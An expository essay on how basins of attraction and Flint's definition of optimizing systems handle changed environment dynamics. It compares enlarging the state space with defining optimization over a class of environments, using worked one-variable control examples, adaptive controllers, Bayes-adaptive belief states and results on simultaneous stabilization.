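# Robust convergence across changing environment dynamics

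## Basins of attraction and what changes when the dynamics change

Robust convergence is the tendency of a system to reach the same small set of states from many different starting points, and to keep doing so when something disturbs it. Examples include a room heated under thermostat control, a balancing robot, and a computer program that homes in on the solution of an equation. Mathematicians and engineers have studied this tendency since the nineteenth century, mostly under the name of stability, and some AI researchers now treat it as the defining feature of optimization. These accounts usually consider disturbances that change the system's current state, as when a window lets in cold air or somebody shoves the robot. Giving the robot a heavy load or wiring its motor backwards changes its dynamics instead, so it moves differently from every state it could be in, even if its current state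 is unchanged.

### State, dynamics and basin

The *state* of a system is the list of everything that varies over time in the model of it. For a swinging pendulum, the state is its angle and speed. *Feedback Systems*, a control-engineering textbook by Åström and Murray (2008), requires the state to include everything needed to predict the future motion, so that knowing the past adds nothing. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and any action applied to the system. In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, which gives the rate of change dx/dt for each state x.

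Many systems contain a controller, a part that turns measurements into actions. An early example is the steam engine's centrifugal governor, in which two balls spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls fly apart and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine and brings the balls back together. Because the engine and governor act on each other, Åström and Murray analyse them as a single system, the *closed loop*. Changing either part changes the dynamics of the whole loop.

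The *target set* is the small set of states towards which a system tends, and the *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which it reaches them. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the ordinary pendulum as an easy case. It comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts, so its basin contains every starting state. The basin is smaller when the pendulum has to be balanced upright on a moving pivot. Åström and Murray derive a control law for this that works when the pendulum starts near the vertical, but from further away it may settle somewhere else or swing over the top several times.

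Basins are also hard to measure. The Santa Fe article describes work by Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz on a ring of coupled oscillators. They found that a simple box drawn to approximate a basin misses more than 99% of its points, which lie along thin tentacles. Tests close to the target can therefore give a poor idea of a basin's size, let alone its shape.

### Flint's definition

In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defined optimization in terms of an *optimizing system*, which tends to move into a target set from anywhere in a larger basin and keeps tending towards that same set despite perturbations. Flint treats the whole closed loop as the system, without dividing it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, so a tree qualifies even though nobody could say which part of it does the optimizing. The target set has to be smaller than the basin, which rules out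 a capped bottle of water, because the water merely stays where it was. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because after a push it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

Flint's opening example is a program that computes the square root of two by searching for the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)². It begins with an estimate, 1.0, computes the slope of the function there, which is 4x(x² − 2), moves the estimate slightly downhill, and repeats. The slope at 1.0 is −4, so with a step size of 0.01 the estimate goes to 1.04, and after dozens of steps it reaches 1.4142. If someone stops the program halfway with a debugger, overwrites the estimate with 3, and lets it continue, the next step takes the estimate to 2.16, the one after that to 1.93, and it ends at the same 1.4142. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a working variable like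 this.

Flint counts every number the variable can hold as a possible start, but some of them don't lead to √2. An estimate of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. A slightly negative one ends at −√2. With a step size of 0.01, a start above about 7.2 overshoots by more at every step and diverges. The basin is wide, but it has edges, as Flint acknowledges basins generally do.

The debugger could also overwrite the step size. With a step size of 0.2, the program fails even from a good start. The estimate goes from 1.5 to 1.2, then 1.74, then 0.32, and keeps jumping without settling on the root. Flint says explicitly that the program is robust only to changes in the estimate. The estimate is the state of the search, and the step size is part of the rule that updates it.

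### Three kinds of disturbance

In the steam engine example, the governor is set for a certain speed. If someone briefly presses a brake against the flywheel, the engine's speed drops but its rules stay the same, and it recovers if and only if the new speed lies in the basin. A single perturbation of the state adds nothing to the idea of a basin, because a system moved to another point in its basin is in the same position as one that started there. Flint's phrase "despite perturbations" therefore adds to the definition only if it covers something more, such as repeated perturbations or a change in the rules.

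Suppose next that a workman couples a second machine to the shaft and leaves it there. This is a lasting change in the dynamics, because the same speed and throttle now give a different acceleration. A good governor compensates, and Åström and Murray describe the speed it holds as roughly independent of the load. Trained robots compensate less well. *RoboAda* (2026) starts from the observation that robot policies succeed less often when the physics changes in ways they cannot sense, and it tests a remedy on five such policies across 40 manipulation tasks.

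The task can also change, as when the owner wants a different speed. The engine and its load are the same, so the engine still settles at the same speed as before, but that is no longer the speed the owner wants.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, makes similar distinctions. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists four things that can vary between settings: where the system starts, its dynamics, the reward, and what the learner observes. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) uses the term "task generalisation" when only the reward changes and "dynamics generalisation" when only the dynamics change. Changes in the dynamics usually come as a *family of dynamics*, a set of rules indexed by a parameter. For example, Jeen's experiments multiply the masses and damping of simulated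 walking bodies by factors from 0.5 to 2, and each factor gives one member of the family.

The distinction between disturbing a system's state and changing its equations predates robot learning. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, trace the study of the first to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis, which dealt with the stability of single trajectories under fixed equations. In 1937 Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin studied the second. They added small terms to the two equations of a system in the plane and asked whether a slight continuous distortion of the plane would carry the old trajectories onto the new ones. If such a distortion exists for every small enough addition, the system is "rough", or, in the later English term, *structurally stable*. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that in higher dimensions some systems have no structurally stable system near them.

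The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Rough system* also records a looser usage, in which one particular property of a system survives a small change to it. This is closer to what matters here, where the property is reaching the target, but it still covers only small changes, which excludes a motor wired backwards.

In *Stable or robust* (2002), Erica Jen compared stability and structural stability with a wider notion, robustness, by which Jen meant the persistence of some feature of a system. The disturbances relevant to robustness often come in groups, and Jen argued that they differ in kind from those of stability theory. Studying them requires looking at how the system is organised, the assumptions about its environment built into it, and the history that produced it. Flint's "perturbations" could mean any of these kinds of disturbance, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

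### A system with one number

A very small system shows the difference between a knock and a changed rule in full. Its state is a single number x, and its dynamics are

dx/dt = x + b·u.

With no action (u = 0), the number x moves away from zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero. The action u can take any value between −1 and 1. The parameter b is the motor's gain, whose size sets the strength of the push and whose sign sets its direction. The target set is the single point 0, and the controller always pushes towards it as hard as it can, using u = −sign x, which is −1 when x is positive, +1 when x is negative, and 0 when x is zero.

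Take b positive and start at some positive x₀. The action is −1, so dx/dt = x − b. If x₀ is smaller than b, this rate is negative, x falls, and the fall speeds up as x gets smaller. The exact solution is

x(t) = b − (b − x₀)eᵗ,

which reaches zero at time ln(b/(b − x₀)). If x₀ equals b, the push and the drift cancel and x stays put. If x₀ is larger than b, the drift wins and x grows without limit. Negative starts are the mirror image. The basin is therefore the open interval (−b, b).

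When b is negative, the controller still applies −1 for positive x, but the motor turns this into an upward push, so dx/dt = x + |b|, which is always positive. For negative x, the rate is always negative. The state therefore diverges from every starting point except 0, so the basin contains only 0, and even the smallest disturbance there makes the state diverge.

| Gain b | Basin | Length of basin | From a start at x = 0.8 |
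|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−2, 2) | 4 | reaches 0 at time 0.51 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | reaches 0 at time 1.61 |
| 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | runs away |
| −1 | only the point 0 | 0 | runs away |

The start at 0.8 fails for different reasons in the last two rows. With b = 0.6, the strongest available push is 0.6 and the drift at that point is 0.8, so no controller could bring x back. With b = −1, the motor is strong enough, but the controller pushes x the wrong way. The opposite rule, u = sign x, would have the basin of attraction (−1, 1), the same as the original rule with b = 1.

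When b is 1, x still returns to 0 after a perturbation moves it from 0.3 to 0.7. If b drops from 1 to 0.6 while x is at 0.7, x no longer returns to 0, even though the drop did not move x. If b stays at 1 and only the desired resting point changes, from 0 to 0.5, x still settles at 0.

The example also shows why structural stability doesn't quite capture whether a given start reaches the target. Substituting y = 0.3x into the system with b = 2 gives the equation for b = 0.6. The trajectories of the two systems therefore differ only in scale, and the systems behave alike by Andronov and Pontryagin's standard. (Their definition concerns smooth equations, and this controller switches abruptly at zero, but the comparison still applies.) Yet the start at 0.8 reaches the target in one system and not in the other, so determining whether a start arrives requires looking at the basins.

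The change at b = 0 is more drastic. In the one-number system, zero attracts nearby points for every positive b and repels them for every negative b. Åström and Murray call a parameter value where a system's behaviour changes qualitatively a *bifurcation*. Their linear model of a bicycle has two, at about 6 and 10 metres per second, and is self-stabilizing between those speeds and unstable outside them.

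One of the survey's four categories is hard to apply here. Suppose the motor works but the sensor's sign is reversed, so the controller receives −x. It then applies u = sign x, and with b = 1 the closed loop obeys dx/dt = x + sign x. A working sensor with b = −1 gives the same equation. A researcher who treats controller and environment separately will classify the first fault as a change in observation and the second as a change in dynamics. Flint, who treats the loop as a whole, counts them as the same change.

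### Policies with and without memory

A *policy* is a rule that turns observations into actions. The rule u = −sign x is a *memoryless policy* because the action depends only on the present observation. At x = 0.5 it gives −1, even if −1 has repeatedly made things worse. A *memory-based policy* also uses past observations and actions. For example, a controller can store one bit, s = +1 or −1, and apply u = −s·sign x. At x = 0.5 it gives −1 if s is +1, and +1 if s is −1. If the motion so far determines s, the controller *adapts*, meaning that experience of the present environment changes its response to the same observation while the formula stays the same.

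A neural network with frozen weights can adapt through its memory. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and freezing them means they no longer change. A recurrent network, one common design with memory, carries a list of numbers h from each step to the next. At every step it uses h and the current observation o to compute an action u = g(h, o), and then a new list h′ = f(h, o, u). The weights fix the functions f and g, but h depends on what has happened since the network was switched on. Two copies of the same network can therefore respond to the same observation with different actions after a minute in two different robots.

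Roboticists use several such stores. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes policies that compress recent experience into one vector, and others that keep the raw history of observations and actions and reread it at each step. With the second method, a legged robot can walk better after its early falls. A third group updates temporary weights during deployment and discards them afterwards; one such system updates them over 8,000 time steps of history. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot policy of the raw-history type, which receives a window of recent observations and actions from the same episode and adapts without changing its weights. The report also notes that the latest stretch of history is so similar to the next one that the model can do well in training just by copying its last actions, which means that a policy with a memory can still hardly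 adapt.

Control engineers get the same effect without a neural network. In Åström and Murray's account of noise-cancelling headphones, outside noise n produces a sound z inside the headphone according to dz/dt = a₀z + b₀n, where nobody knows a₀ or b₀ (a₀ is negative, so the sound dies away when the noise stops). A filter imitates the process with settings of its own, dw/dt = aw + bn, and an inner microphone supplies the error e = w − z. The controller then adjusts the settings by a fixed law, with α a positive constant:

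da/dt = −αwe and db/dt = −αne.

We can show that this works by combining the squared error and the squared mistakes in the two settings into one quantity, V = ½(αe² + (a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²). Its rate of change is αa₀e². Since a₀ is negative, V falls as long as e is nonzero, even though the law doesn't use a₀ or b₀.

Experience changes the controller's settings, a and b. Because they vary over time, they are also part of the closed loop's state, by the definition given at the start. Much of the disagreement about robust convergence is over whether to describe them as part of the controller or part of the state, and it reduces to two questions.

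One open question is whether Flint's definition needs restating. It may be enough to expand the state to include the motor's gain and the controller's memory, so that reversing the motor counts as another perturbation of the state. Or the definition may have to cover a family of dynamics, with a measure such as the *common basin* (the starts that succeed under every member) or the *average basin* (the size of the basin averaged over the family with stated weights). Another open question is whether a controller that adapts differs in kind from one that does not, or only in degree. A policy that calculates its speed from two successive positions already responds to the same position in different ways, and few people would call that learning about the environment. A difference in kind would need a criterion that separates such a policy from one that detects that its motor is wired backwards.

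## The view that a larger state space already covers changed dynamics

One view is that Flint's definition doesn't need to be restated to cover changed dynamics. A heavier load, a new obstacle or a reversed motor is a fact about how matter is arranged, so a complete enough description of the system already includes it. A change in the dynamics is then an ordinary perturbation to a coordinate that the simpler model left out.

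### A ball in a valley

Flint's own examples fit this view. A ball rolls around a valley until it rests at the bottom. If someone changes its position or speed on the way down, it still gets there, so the system is robust along those dimensions. It is fragile along many others. For example, if the ball becomes a cube, it no longer rolls to the bottom. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball down. Without the robot, a barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a capable robot lifts the ball over it.

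For someone who models only the ball's position and speed, the barrier changes the dynamics, because a ball that used to roll on from a given place now stops there. Flint models the valley, the ball and the robot as one closed system, so the barrier is just another rearrangement of its parts. Robustness, for Flint, depends on how many dimensions of the system one can disturb without stopping it from reaching its target, and by how much. The robot makes the system robust along more dimensions, and Flint concludes that a continuous gradient runs from the ball alone to the ball with the robot, with no line between systems that optimize and systems that don't. (The robot also adds fragile dimensions. Flipping one bit of its code can disable it, and changing a sign in the right place can make it carry the ball to the highest point.)

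Flint stresses that the configurations of a computer running gradient descent are the arrangements of its atoms, not just the values of the current estimate. In the square-root program, the computer stores the step size η in memory alongside the estimate x, so overwriting either one moves a point in the (x, η) plane. One step takes x to x(1 − 4η(x² − 2)), which is further from zero than x whenever x² is greater than 2 + 1/(2η). This limit is the outer edge of the basin, and it moves in from about 7.2 to about 3.5 as the step size rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Very close to √2, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 16η, so above η = 0.125 the root no longer attracts even nearby estimates. The run with a step size of 0.2 failed because it lay outside the basin in the (x, η) plane.

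### The parameter as a coordinate

The same construction works for any family of dynamics with a parameter p. If the members of the family obey dx/dt = f(x, u, p), one can treat p as a further state variable and give it the equation

dp/dt = 0.

The family is now a single system whose starting states are pairs (x, p). Each member of the family is this system restricted to one value of p.

For the one-number system with the controller u = −sign x, the enlarged system is

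dx/dt = x − b·sign x, db/dt = 0.

With x on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the basins (−b, b) for positive gains form a wedge, |x| < b, with its tip at the origin. Below the tip, only the line x = 0 remains.

At x = 0.9 and b = 1, the point lies inside the wedge, and x would reach zero after 2.3 units of time. If the gain drops to 0.7, x is at first unchanged, but the point moves straight down out of the wedge, and x starts to grow. The same drop at x = 0.5 is harmless, because (0.5, 0.7) is still inside. After the drop at x = 0.9, the system can still recover if someone restores the gain within about 0.4 units of time, while x is below 1.

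Both measures for families can be read off the wedge. For gains between 0.6 and 2, the common basin is (−0.6, 0.6), the interval that every slice shares. If gains in that range are weighted uniformly, the average basin is the area of the wedge over that range divided by the length of the range, or 3.64/1.4 = 2.6.

The enlarged state space also covers a gain that changes during a run, which a family of fixed rules leaves out. Suppose the motor wears and its gain decays according to db/dt = −cb. No single value of b describes this motor, but the enlarged system only needs a new second equation. Solving the two equations shows that x reaches zero exactly when its initial value satisfies |x| < b/(1 + c), where b is the initial gain. With c = 0.25 and an initial gain of 1, a start at 0.9 fails, although it succeeds when the gain stays at 1. Adding a clock to the state handles changes that follow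 a timetable, such as a reversal at noon. Monash University's lecture notes *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis* make the general point that when the parameters of one system depend on the variables of another, an observer can treat them as two systems or as a single larger one.

### Is the clause on perturbations redundant?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a review of Flint's essay that the clause about continuing "despite perturbations" is redundant as long as the system stays in its basin. This is clearly right for perturbations that change x while the gain stays fixed.

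For changed dynamics, it depends on which basin one means. The basin at b = 1 is the interval (−1, 1). A drop in the gain to 0.7 can leave x inside that interval and still make it run away, so here the clause asks for something that the basin doesn't guarantee. If the basin is the wedge, the clause is redundant again, because the wedge already records what follows from every combination of position and gain. Someone who favours the larger state can count this as a point for it, since one notion then does all the work. But the wedge contains much more information than the interval. An engineer who has only ever run the motor at b = 1 can measure the interval and knows nothing of the rest of the wedge. (Kosoy draws a different lesson from such cases, and wants agency defined over a whole class of universes.)

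Repeated pushes don't justify the clause either. With b = 1, suppose something pushes x outward by 0.3 every 0.2 units of time. Starting from rest, the system would recover from one such push, but the next arrives before it has fully recovered, and the fifth takes x past 1. Kosoy's condition covers this case too, provided one judges each push from the system's state when the push arrives.

### The controller's memory as more coordinates

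For the one-bit controller, u = −s·sign x, the successful starts form the original wedge if s stays at +1 and its mirror image at negative gains if s stays at −1. With an added rule for changing the bit, the controller checks the distance |x| every 0.1 units of time and flips s if the distance has grown since the last check.

If this controller starts at x = 0.3 with b = −1 and the wrong bit, s = +1, it pushes x outward to 0.44 by the first check, then flips the bit and brings x to zero 0.57 time units later. For this gain and initial bit, the method works for every start within 2e^(−0.1) − 1, or about 0.81, of zero. With the right initial bit the limit is 1, so starting with the wrong one shrinks the basin by about a fifth.

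An engineer would naturally say that this controller finds out how the motor is wired. In the enlarged description, a point with five coordinates (x, b, s, the last reading, and the time since the last check) moves according to one unchanging rule. The controller responds differently to x = 0.5 before and after the flip, but it always responds the same way to x = 0.5 together with s = +1. *A General Theory of Intelligence* similarly argues that no fixed computation describes an adaptive system's answers to the same problem, because they change with experience, but that the designer still specifies computations at a higher level. The proof for the noise-cancelling headphones also used an enlarged space, since its quantity V combined the error with the controller's two settings.

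Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, carry this out for neural-network controllers that go on learning while they run. Their state is a pair: the probability distribution μ of the physical system's state, and the network's parameters θ. At each step

μₙ₊₁ = P(θₙ)μₙ and θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − δΓG(μₙ, θₙ).

Here P(θ) is the effect of the dynamics under the controller θ, G is the slope of the average loss, δ is the learning rate, and Γ is a fixed matrix that scales the updates. When δ is zero, θ stays fixed, like a parameter whose rate of change is zero, and there is a family of equilibria with at least one for each controller. For small positive δ, and under conditions on how quickly the physical system settles and how the loss responds to θ, they prove that the physical distribution and the parameters return together to one equilibrium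 after a small enough disturbance. The slow part of the return takes time proportional to 1/δ. The enlarged state therefore supports theorems about convergence, although this one is local and concerns a single physical system.

Putting memory into the state also helps determine what condition a controller is in after it has adapted once. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopedia article, divides an adaptive controller into a lower level that applies a control policy and an upper level that selects it. It treats each task as an input to the upper level, whose condition after the task depends only on the task and its condition before. A controller is "potentially adaptive" to a set of tasks if, from its present condition, it would eventually perform well on whichever one it met. It is "compatibly adaptive" if it remains potentially adaptive to the set after any sequence of those tasks. Suppose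 the stored bit can flip only once. For starts close enough to zero, the controller is potentially adaptive to both wirings. But if somebody reverses the motor and later restores the original wiring, x diverges, because the first adaptation left the bit at a value for which the original wiring's basin contains only the point 0.

### Beliefs as coordinates

The enlarged state described so far includes the true gain b, which an outside observer may know but the controller doesn't. Decision theorists have a version that replaces b with something the controller could calculate. This is a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible values of b given everything observed so far. A decision problem whose states each combine a physical state and a belief is a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*.

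Suppose b is either 1 or −1, and p is the probability that it is 1. The sensor is noisy, so after a short test push it shows the true direction of the motor only 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 4 after each observation that fits b = 1 and divides them by 4 after each that fits b = −1. Starting from even odds, one fitting observation takes p to 0.8 and a second takes it to 0.94. If x now stands for the sensor's reading, the probability of the next reading x′ after an action u is

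P(x′ | x, p, u) = p·P(x′ | x, u, b = 1) + (1 − p)·P(x′ | x, u, b = −1),

and x′ in turn determines the next p. Nothing in this rule is unknown. Two possible environments have become one environment with known probabilities, and its best policy needs no memory beyond the pair (x, p). Exploration needs no separate treatment, because a test push is simply an action whose effect on p is worth its effect on x.

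Control theory calls a related idea dual control. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia survey, describes "active adaptive" controllers, which take into account that more observations are coming and regulate their learning accordingly. "Passive" controllers use the measurements they have and ignore future ones, so in effect they plan as if p would never change again. The survey reports that researchers had studied the passive kind far more because its algorithms are much simpler.

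This is the most complete form of the larger-state view, since it turns an ideal learner into a fixed, memoryless rule. But someone has to supply the starting probabilities, which make the set of possible dynamics a weighted family, and the controller handles badly any dynamics that family leaves out. Suppose that after ten observations in favour of b = 1 the motor reverses, an event to which the model assigns zero probability. The odds favour the old wiring by about a million to one, and at 80% reliability it takes about 17 further observations on average to bring them back to even. The controller would recover sooner if the model's designer had included reversals.

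### Adaptive with respect to what?

If an adaptive policy is a fixed rule on a larger state, then the distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive controllers may be only a matter of description. The control theorist Lotfi Zadeh took roughly this position in 1963. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) quotes him as holding that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to.

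*Adaptive Control Theory* gives an example that fits the one-number system exactly. A relay controller pushes at full strength in one direction or the other, as u = −sign x does. Compared with controllers that push in proportion to the error, u = −kx, the relay behaves as if it kept resetting k to 1/|x|, which is 10 at x = 0.1 and 2 at x = 0.5. For this reason, some engineers in the 1950s classed it as "passively adaptive". It stops being adaptive if relays count as ordinary policies. Conversely, a simple servo (a motor that corrects its own position error) becomes adaptive if the only ordinary policies are fixed voltages. *Adaptive Control Theory* regards this arbitrariness as useful, because engineers later come to treat adaptive controllers as ordinary policies.

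*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this point as a theorem. It defines an agent as a function from histories of actions and observations to probabilities of the next action, so an agent is the same thing as a policy, and the function stays fixed however much the agent learns. A *basis* is any set of agents, and a *learning rule* picks one member of the basis after each history. The theorem states that for every agent and environment there are infinitely many bases, none containing the agent, such that the agent behaves exactly as if it were using a learning rule to switch among the basis's members. The paper treats this implicit search as the behavioural mark of learning.

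Even the controller −sign x passes the test if the basis is the three policies "always −1", "always 0" and "always +1". From x = 0.3 with b = 1, it uses "always −1" until x reaches zero and "always 0" from then on, so it looks like a search that ends. If noise keeps moving x to either side of zero, the search never ends, and the controller is a continual learner relative to this basis. It never switches relative to the set of all memoryless policies, because it is one of them. The one-bit controller also switches among constant pushes, but relative to the pair −sign x and +sign x it switches once and stops, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by adaptation.

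The 2025 paper extends the argument to agency in general and to the question of where an agent ends. In one of its examples, taken from Nan Jiang, the boundary of an agent that learns with a neural network could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. The same choice arises for a recurrent network with frozen weights. What lies inside the boundary is a fixed function of the stored list h and the observation if h is left out, but it adapts if h is included. Abel, Barreto and colleagues describe their arguments as purely philosophical and leave a rigorous definition of a frame to later work.

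The theorem applies to every agent, so calling an agent adaptive relative to some basis doesn't distinguish it from any other. That is a good reason to ask which basis is meant, but it doesn't show that every basis is equally informative. *Adaptive Control Theory* itself holds that once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures determine how far a controller adapts. Relabeling a system also doesn't change which states are in its basin. If someone reverses the sign of a simple servo's input, its feedback becomes positive and it oscillates, whether or not we call it adaptive, whereas a human doing the same tracking task reverses their own output in less than half a second. Defenders of the larger state can accept this, because the human's basin covers both signs and the servo's covers only one, which is a difference in extent on Flint's own scale.

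Other definitions are relative in the same way. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), a review across several disciplines, found that the meaning of adaptivity varies among research communities. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* defines a system as adapting to a chosen class of inputs, such as all constants, and notes that "rejects disturbances" would be the better technical term. A constant disturbance is a variable whose rate of change is zero. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls adaptivity a spectrum rather than a threshold. This agrees with Flint's gradient, but the spectrum exists only relative to a stated distribution of tasks and set of contexts.

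### What the larger state leaves open

Adding useless coordinates to the state space can make any system look like a powerful optimizer. A commenter on Flint's essay gave the example of dummy variables that the dynamics reset to zero at every step. Ten dummy bits make the basin of starting states 1,024 times larger but leave the target the same size. A useless parameter that stays constant is less of a problem, because it enlarges the target by the same factor as the basin. The objection applies more strongly to controller memory, since a scratchpad that the program wipes at every step is in effect a set of dummy bits.

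Dropping every coordinate that has no influence on the ones used to define the target removes the dummies. It doesn't help with the commenter's other example, a program that repeatedly sets one variable to zero. The instruction is equally trivial whatever the variable's size, but the program has 256 starting states with an 8-bit variable and about 18 billion billion with a 64-bit one. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate state space, and doubted that observers with different ideas of simplicity would agree on the result. Comparing two controllers in the same state space avoids most of these problems, which remain when a single system is given an absolute score.

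The target also changes from a point to part of the line x = 0 in the (x, b) plane, because the controller cannot affect b. If the target were the single point (0, 1), every run starting with a gain other than 1 would fail, however well the controller worked. Flint wrote that it was unclear whether dynamical systems theory studies attractors that constrain only some of a system's dimensions. Kosoy replied that it does, and that such sets are entirely standard.

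They are standard, but they need limits. If the target is the line x = 0 at all positive gains b, the wedge around it narrows to nothing near b = 0, so no fixed size of perturbation is safe everywhere along the line. If the target includes only gains from 0.6 to 2, a start at x = 0.1 with b = 2.1 comes to rest just beyond its end. The usual remedy is to restrict the whole state space to gains from 0.6 to 2, but that means choosing a family of dynamics.

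A more philosophical objection is that Flint's states are arrangements of matter and laws of nature are not, so perturbing a state can't change the law of gravitation. This excludes very little in practice, because loads, wiring and worn bearings are all arrangements of matter. A robot that moves from the Earth to the Moon experiences weaker gravity under the same law, and in a simulator the strength of gravity is a number in memory. A definition based on physical perturbations excludes only comparisons between universes with different fundamental laws, which a mathematical model can easily include.

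The hardest question is which parameters should count, and how much. The robot in the valley copes with barriers but fails when somebody flips the wrong bit in its code, and a physical description contains far more ways to break it than anyone would think to list. Counting dimensions gives a bit that can vary the same importance as a barrier. Measuring volume instead makes the answer depend on the scale chosen for each parameter. The average basin of 2.6 was calculated by giving equal weight to equal differences in gain. Giving equal weight to equal ratios, which is just as natural for a motor, yields an average of about 2.3 for the same controller and range of gains.

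## The view that the definition must range over a class of environments

Any account of changed dynamics must specify which parameters may vary and how much each variation counts. Defenders of the larger state do this when they choose a state space. The rival view is that the definition itself should do it, by naming a class of environments and requiring success across that class. The research page *Defining optimization* acknowledges that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted at present, so this change wouldn't overturn a settled usage.

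### Optimization plus learning

Kosoy, who called Flint's clause on perturbations redundant, also thinks that his definition omits something essential about agents. Kosoy's formula is that agency equals optimization plus learning. An optimizing system steers one particular universe towards an outcome, whereas an agent can steer any universe in a whole class without knowing in advance which one it is in. (Kosoy sets aside universes with traps, where an early mistake is irreversible.)

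The one-number system shows why a single environment isn't enough. With b = 1 and the stored bit at +1, the one-bit controller and the fixed rule −sign x apply the same actions from every start between −1 and 1. They have the same basin and trajectories, so no experiment with starting points or knocks inside that basin can tell them apart. They differ only in what they would do in a different environment. If the motor's wiring is reversed, the one-bit controller still reaches zero from nearby starts, while the fixed rule drives x away from zero.

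Kosoy also has a practical reason for the restatement. Without it, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to cover pandemics and runaway warming along with AI, because bacteria optimize for infection and a warming climate can optimize for higher temperatures. These problems need very different remedies. Requiring learning is supposed to separate AI from the other two, but it may not do so sharply. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug it has never encountered, so it also copes with a class of environments.

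Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, built a similar idea on Flint's definition. Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how well it withstands perturbations. Its generality depends on the number and diversity of the tasks it can solve, and on how well it performs in them.

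Flint liked this definition of generality and added that the object should also solve each task in a reasonably broad range of environments. In saying so, Flint concedes much of Kosoy's point. A robot that can put a vase in a hundred places in one room can do many tasks, but it may fail at all of them on a slippery floor. Shah's count mixes changes of target with changes of dynamics, which Flint's addition separates.

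### One policy for all environments, or one for each

The argument for restatement depends on the order of two phrases. Compare these claims about a class of environments:

- For every environment, there is a policy that succeeds in it.
- There is a policy that succeeds in every environment.

The formula ∀μ ∃π means that for each environment μ there is a policy π that works in it, and the policy may differ between environments. The formula ∃π ∀μ means that a single policy works in every environment, which is a much stronger claim.

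Suppose x starts at 0.3 and the gain b is either 1 or −1. Each environment has a memoryless policy that works, −sign x for b = 1 and sign x for b = −1, but no memoryless policy works in both. To get from 0.3 to 0, x has to fall at every point on the way. This requires x + u < 0 when b = 1, so the action u must be below −x, and x − u < 0 when b = −1, so u must be above x. A memoryless policy has one action for each x, and when x is positive no number is both below −x and above x. The one-bit controller avoids this conflict because its action at a given x can differ between the two environments.

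The weaker claim is about the environments, or about a designer who can look at each one and choose a suitable policy. Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example in *Universal Intelligence*. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention. IBM's engineers could no doubt have built a good machine for the new rules. That shows that a suitable policy exists for each set of rules, but the engineers would be the ones finding it.

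Flint noticed the same slip in Shah's definition. A robot needs to know where the vase should go, and if someone writes new coordinates into its memory for each task, then strictly speaking a different object solves each task. Flint suggested describing the robot as a function that takes a goal and returns an object. This is reasonable for goals, which somebody has to supply anyway. Doing the same for dynamics would defeat the purpose, because writing the sign of the gain into the controller's memory removes the ignorance that Kosoy's definition requires.

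Control engineers study the stronger claim as the problem of simultaneous stabilization, which *A general solution to the simultaneous stabilization problem by analytic interpolation* (2024) describes as developing a single controller that can stabilize a variety of systems. The difficulty rises steeply with the number of systems. For one linear system, an engineer who has found one stabilizing controller can easily write down all the others, according to *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems*. For two systems, the problem reduces to stabilizing one system with a controller that is itself stable, and there is an exact test for that. For three, Vincent Blondel and Michel Gevers proved that the problem is "rationally undecidable", meaning that no finite recipe of arithmetic, comparisons and logical steps on the systems' coefficients settles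 every case. *Exact Decision and a Surjective Stabilizer Atlas for Affine Coprime-Factor Segments* (2026) obtains an exact decision, but only for a restricted family of systems. These results show that solving the members of a family separately reveals little about the family as a whole. They concern fixed linear controllers, so they don't limit a controller that switches, as the one-bit controller does.

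Learning theory has a counterpart in the self-optimizing policy, which Hutter (2002) defines in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* as one whose average value converges to the best possible value in whichever environment of the class is the true one. Some classes have no such policy, even though each environment has its own best possible value. When a class has one, the policy that does best against a weighted mixture of the environments is also self-optimizing, so optimizing for the average leads to optimal long-run performance in each environment.

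### Three restatements and their numbers

Let B(π, b) be the basin of policy π when the gain is b, and let w(b) be the weight of gain b, with the weights adding up to 1. The common basin is then the set of starts that lie in every B(π, b), and the average basin is ∫ w(b)·|B(π, b)| db. A third possible replacement for Flint's single basin is the *probable basin* at level p, the set of starts that lie in B(π, b) with probability at least p when b is drawn according to the weights.

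Let P(x) be the probability that the policy succeeds from start x. The probable basin contains the starts where P(x) is at least p, and the average basin is the area under the curve P(x). The common basin depends only on which gains are in the family, not on their weights.

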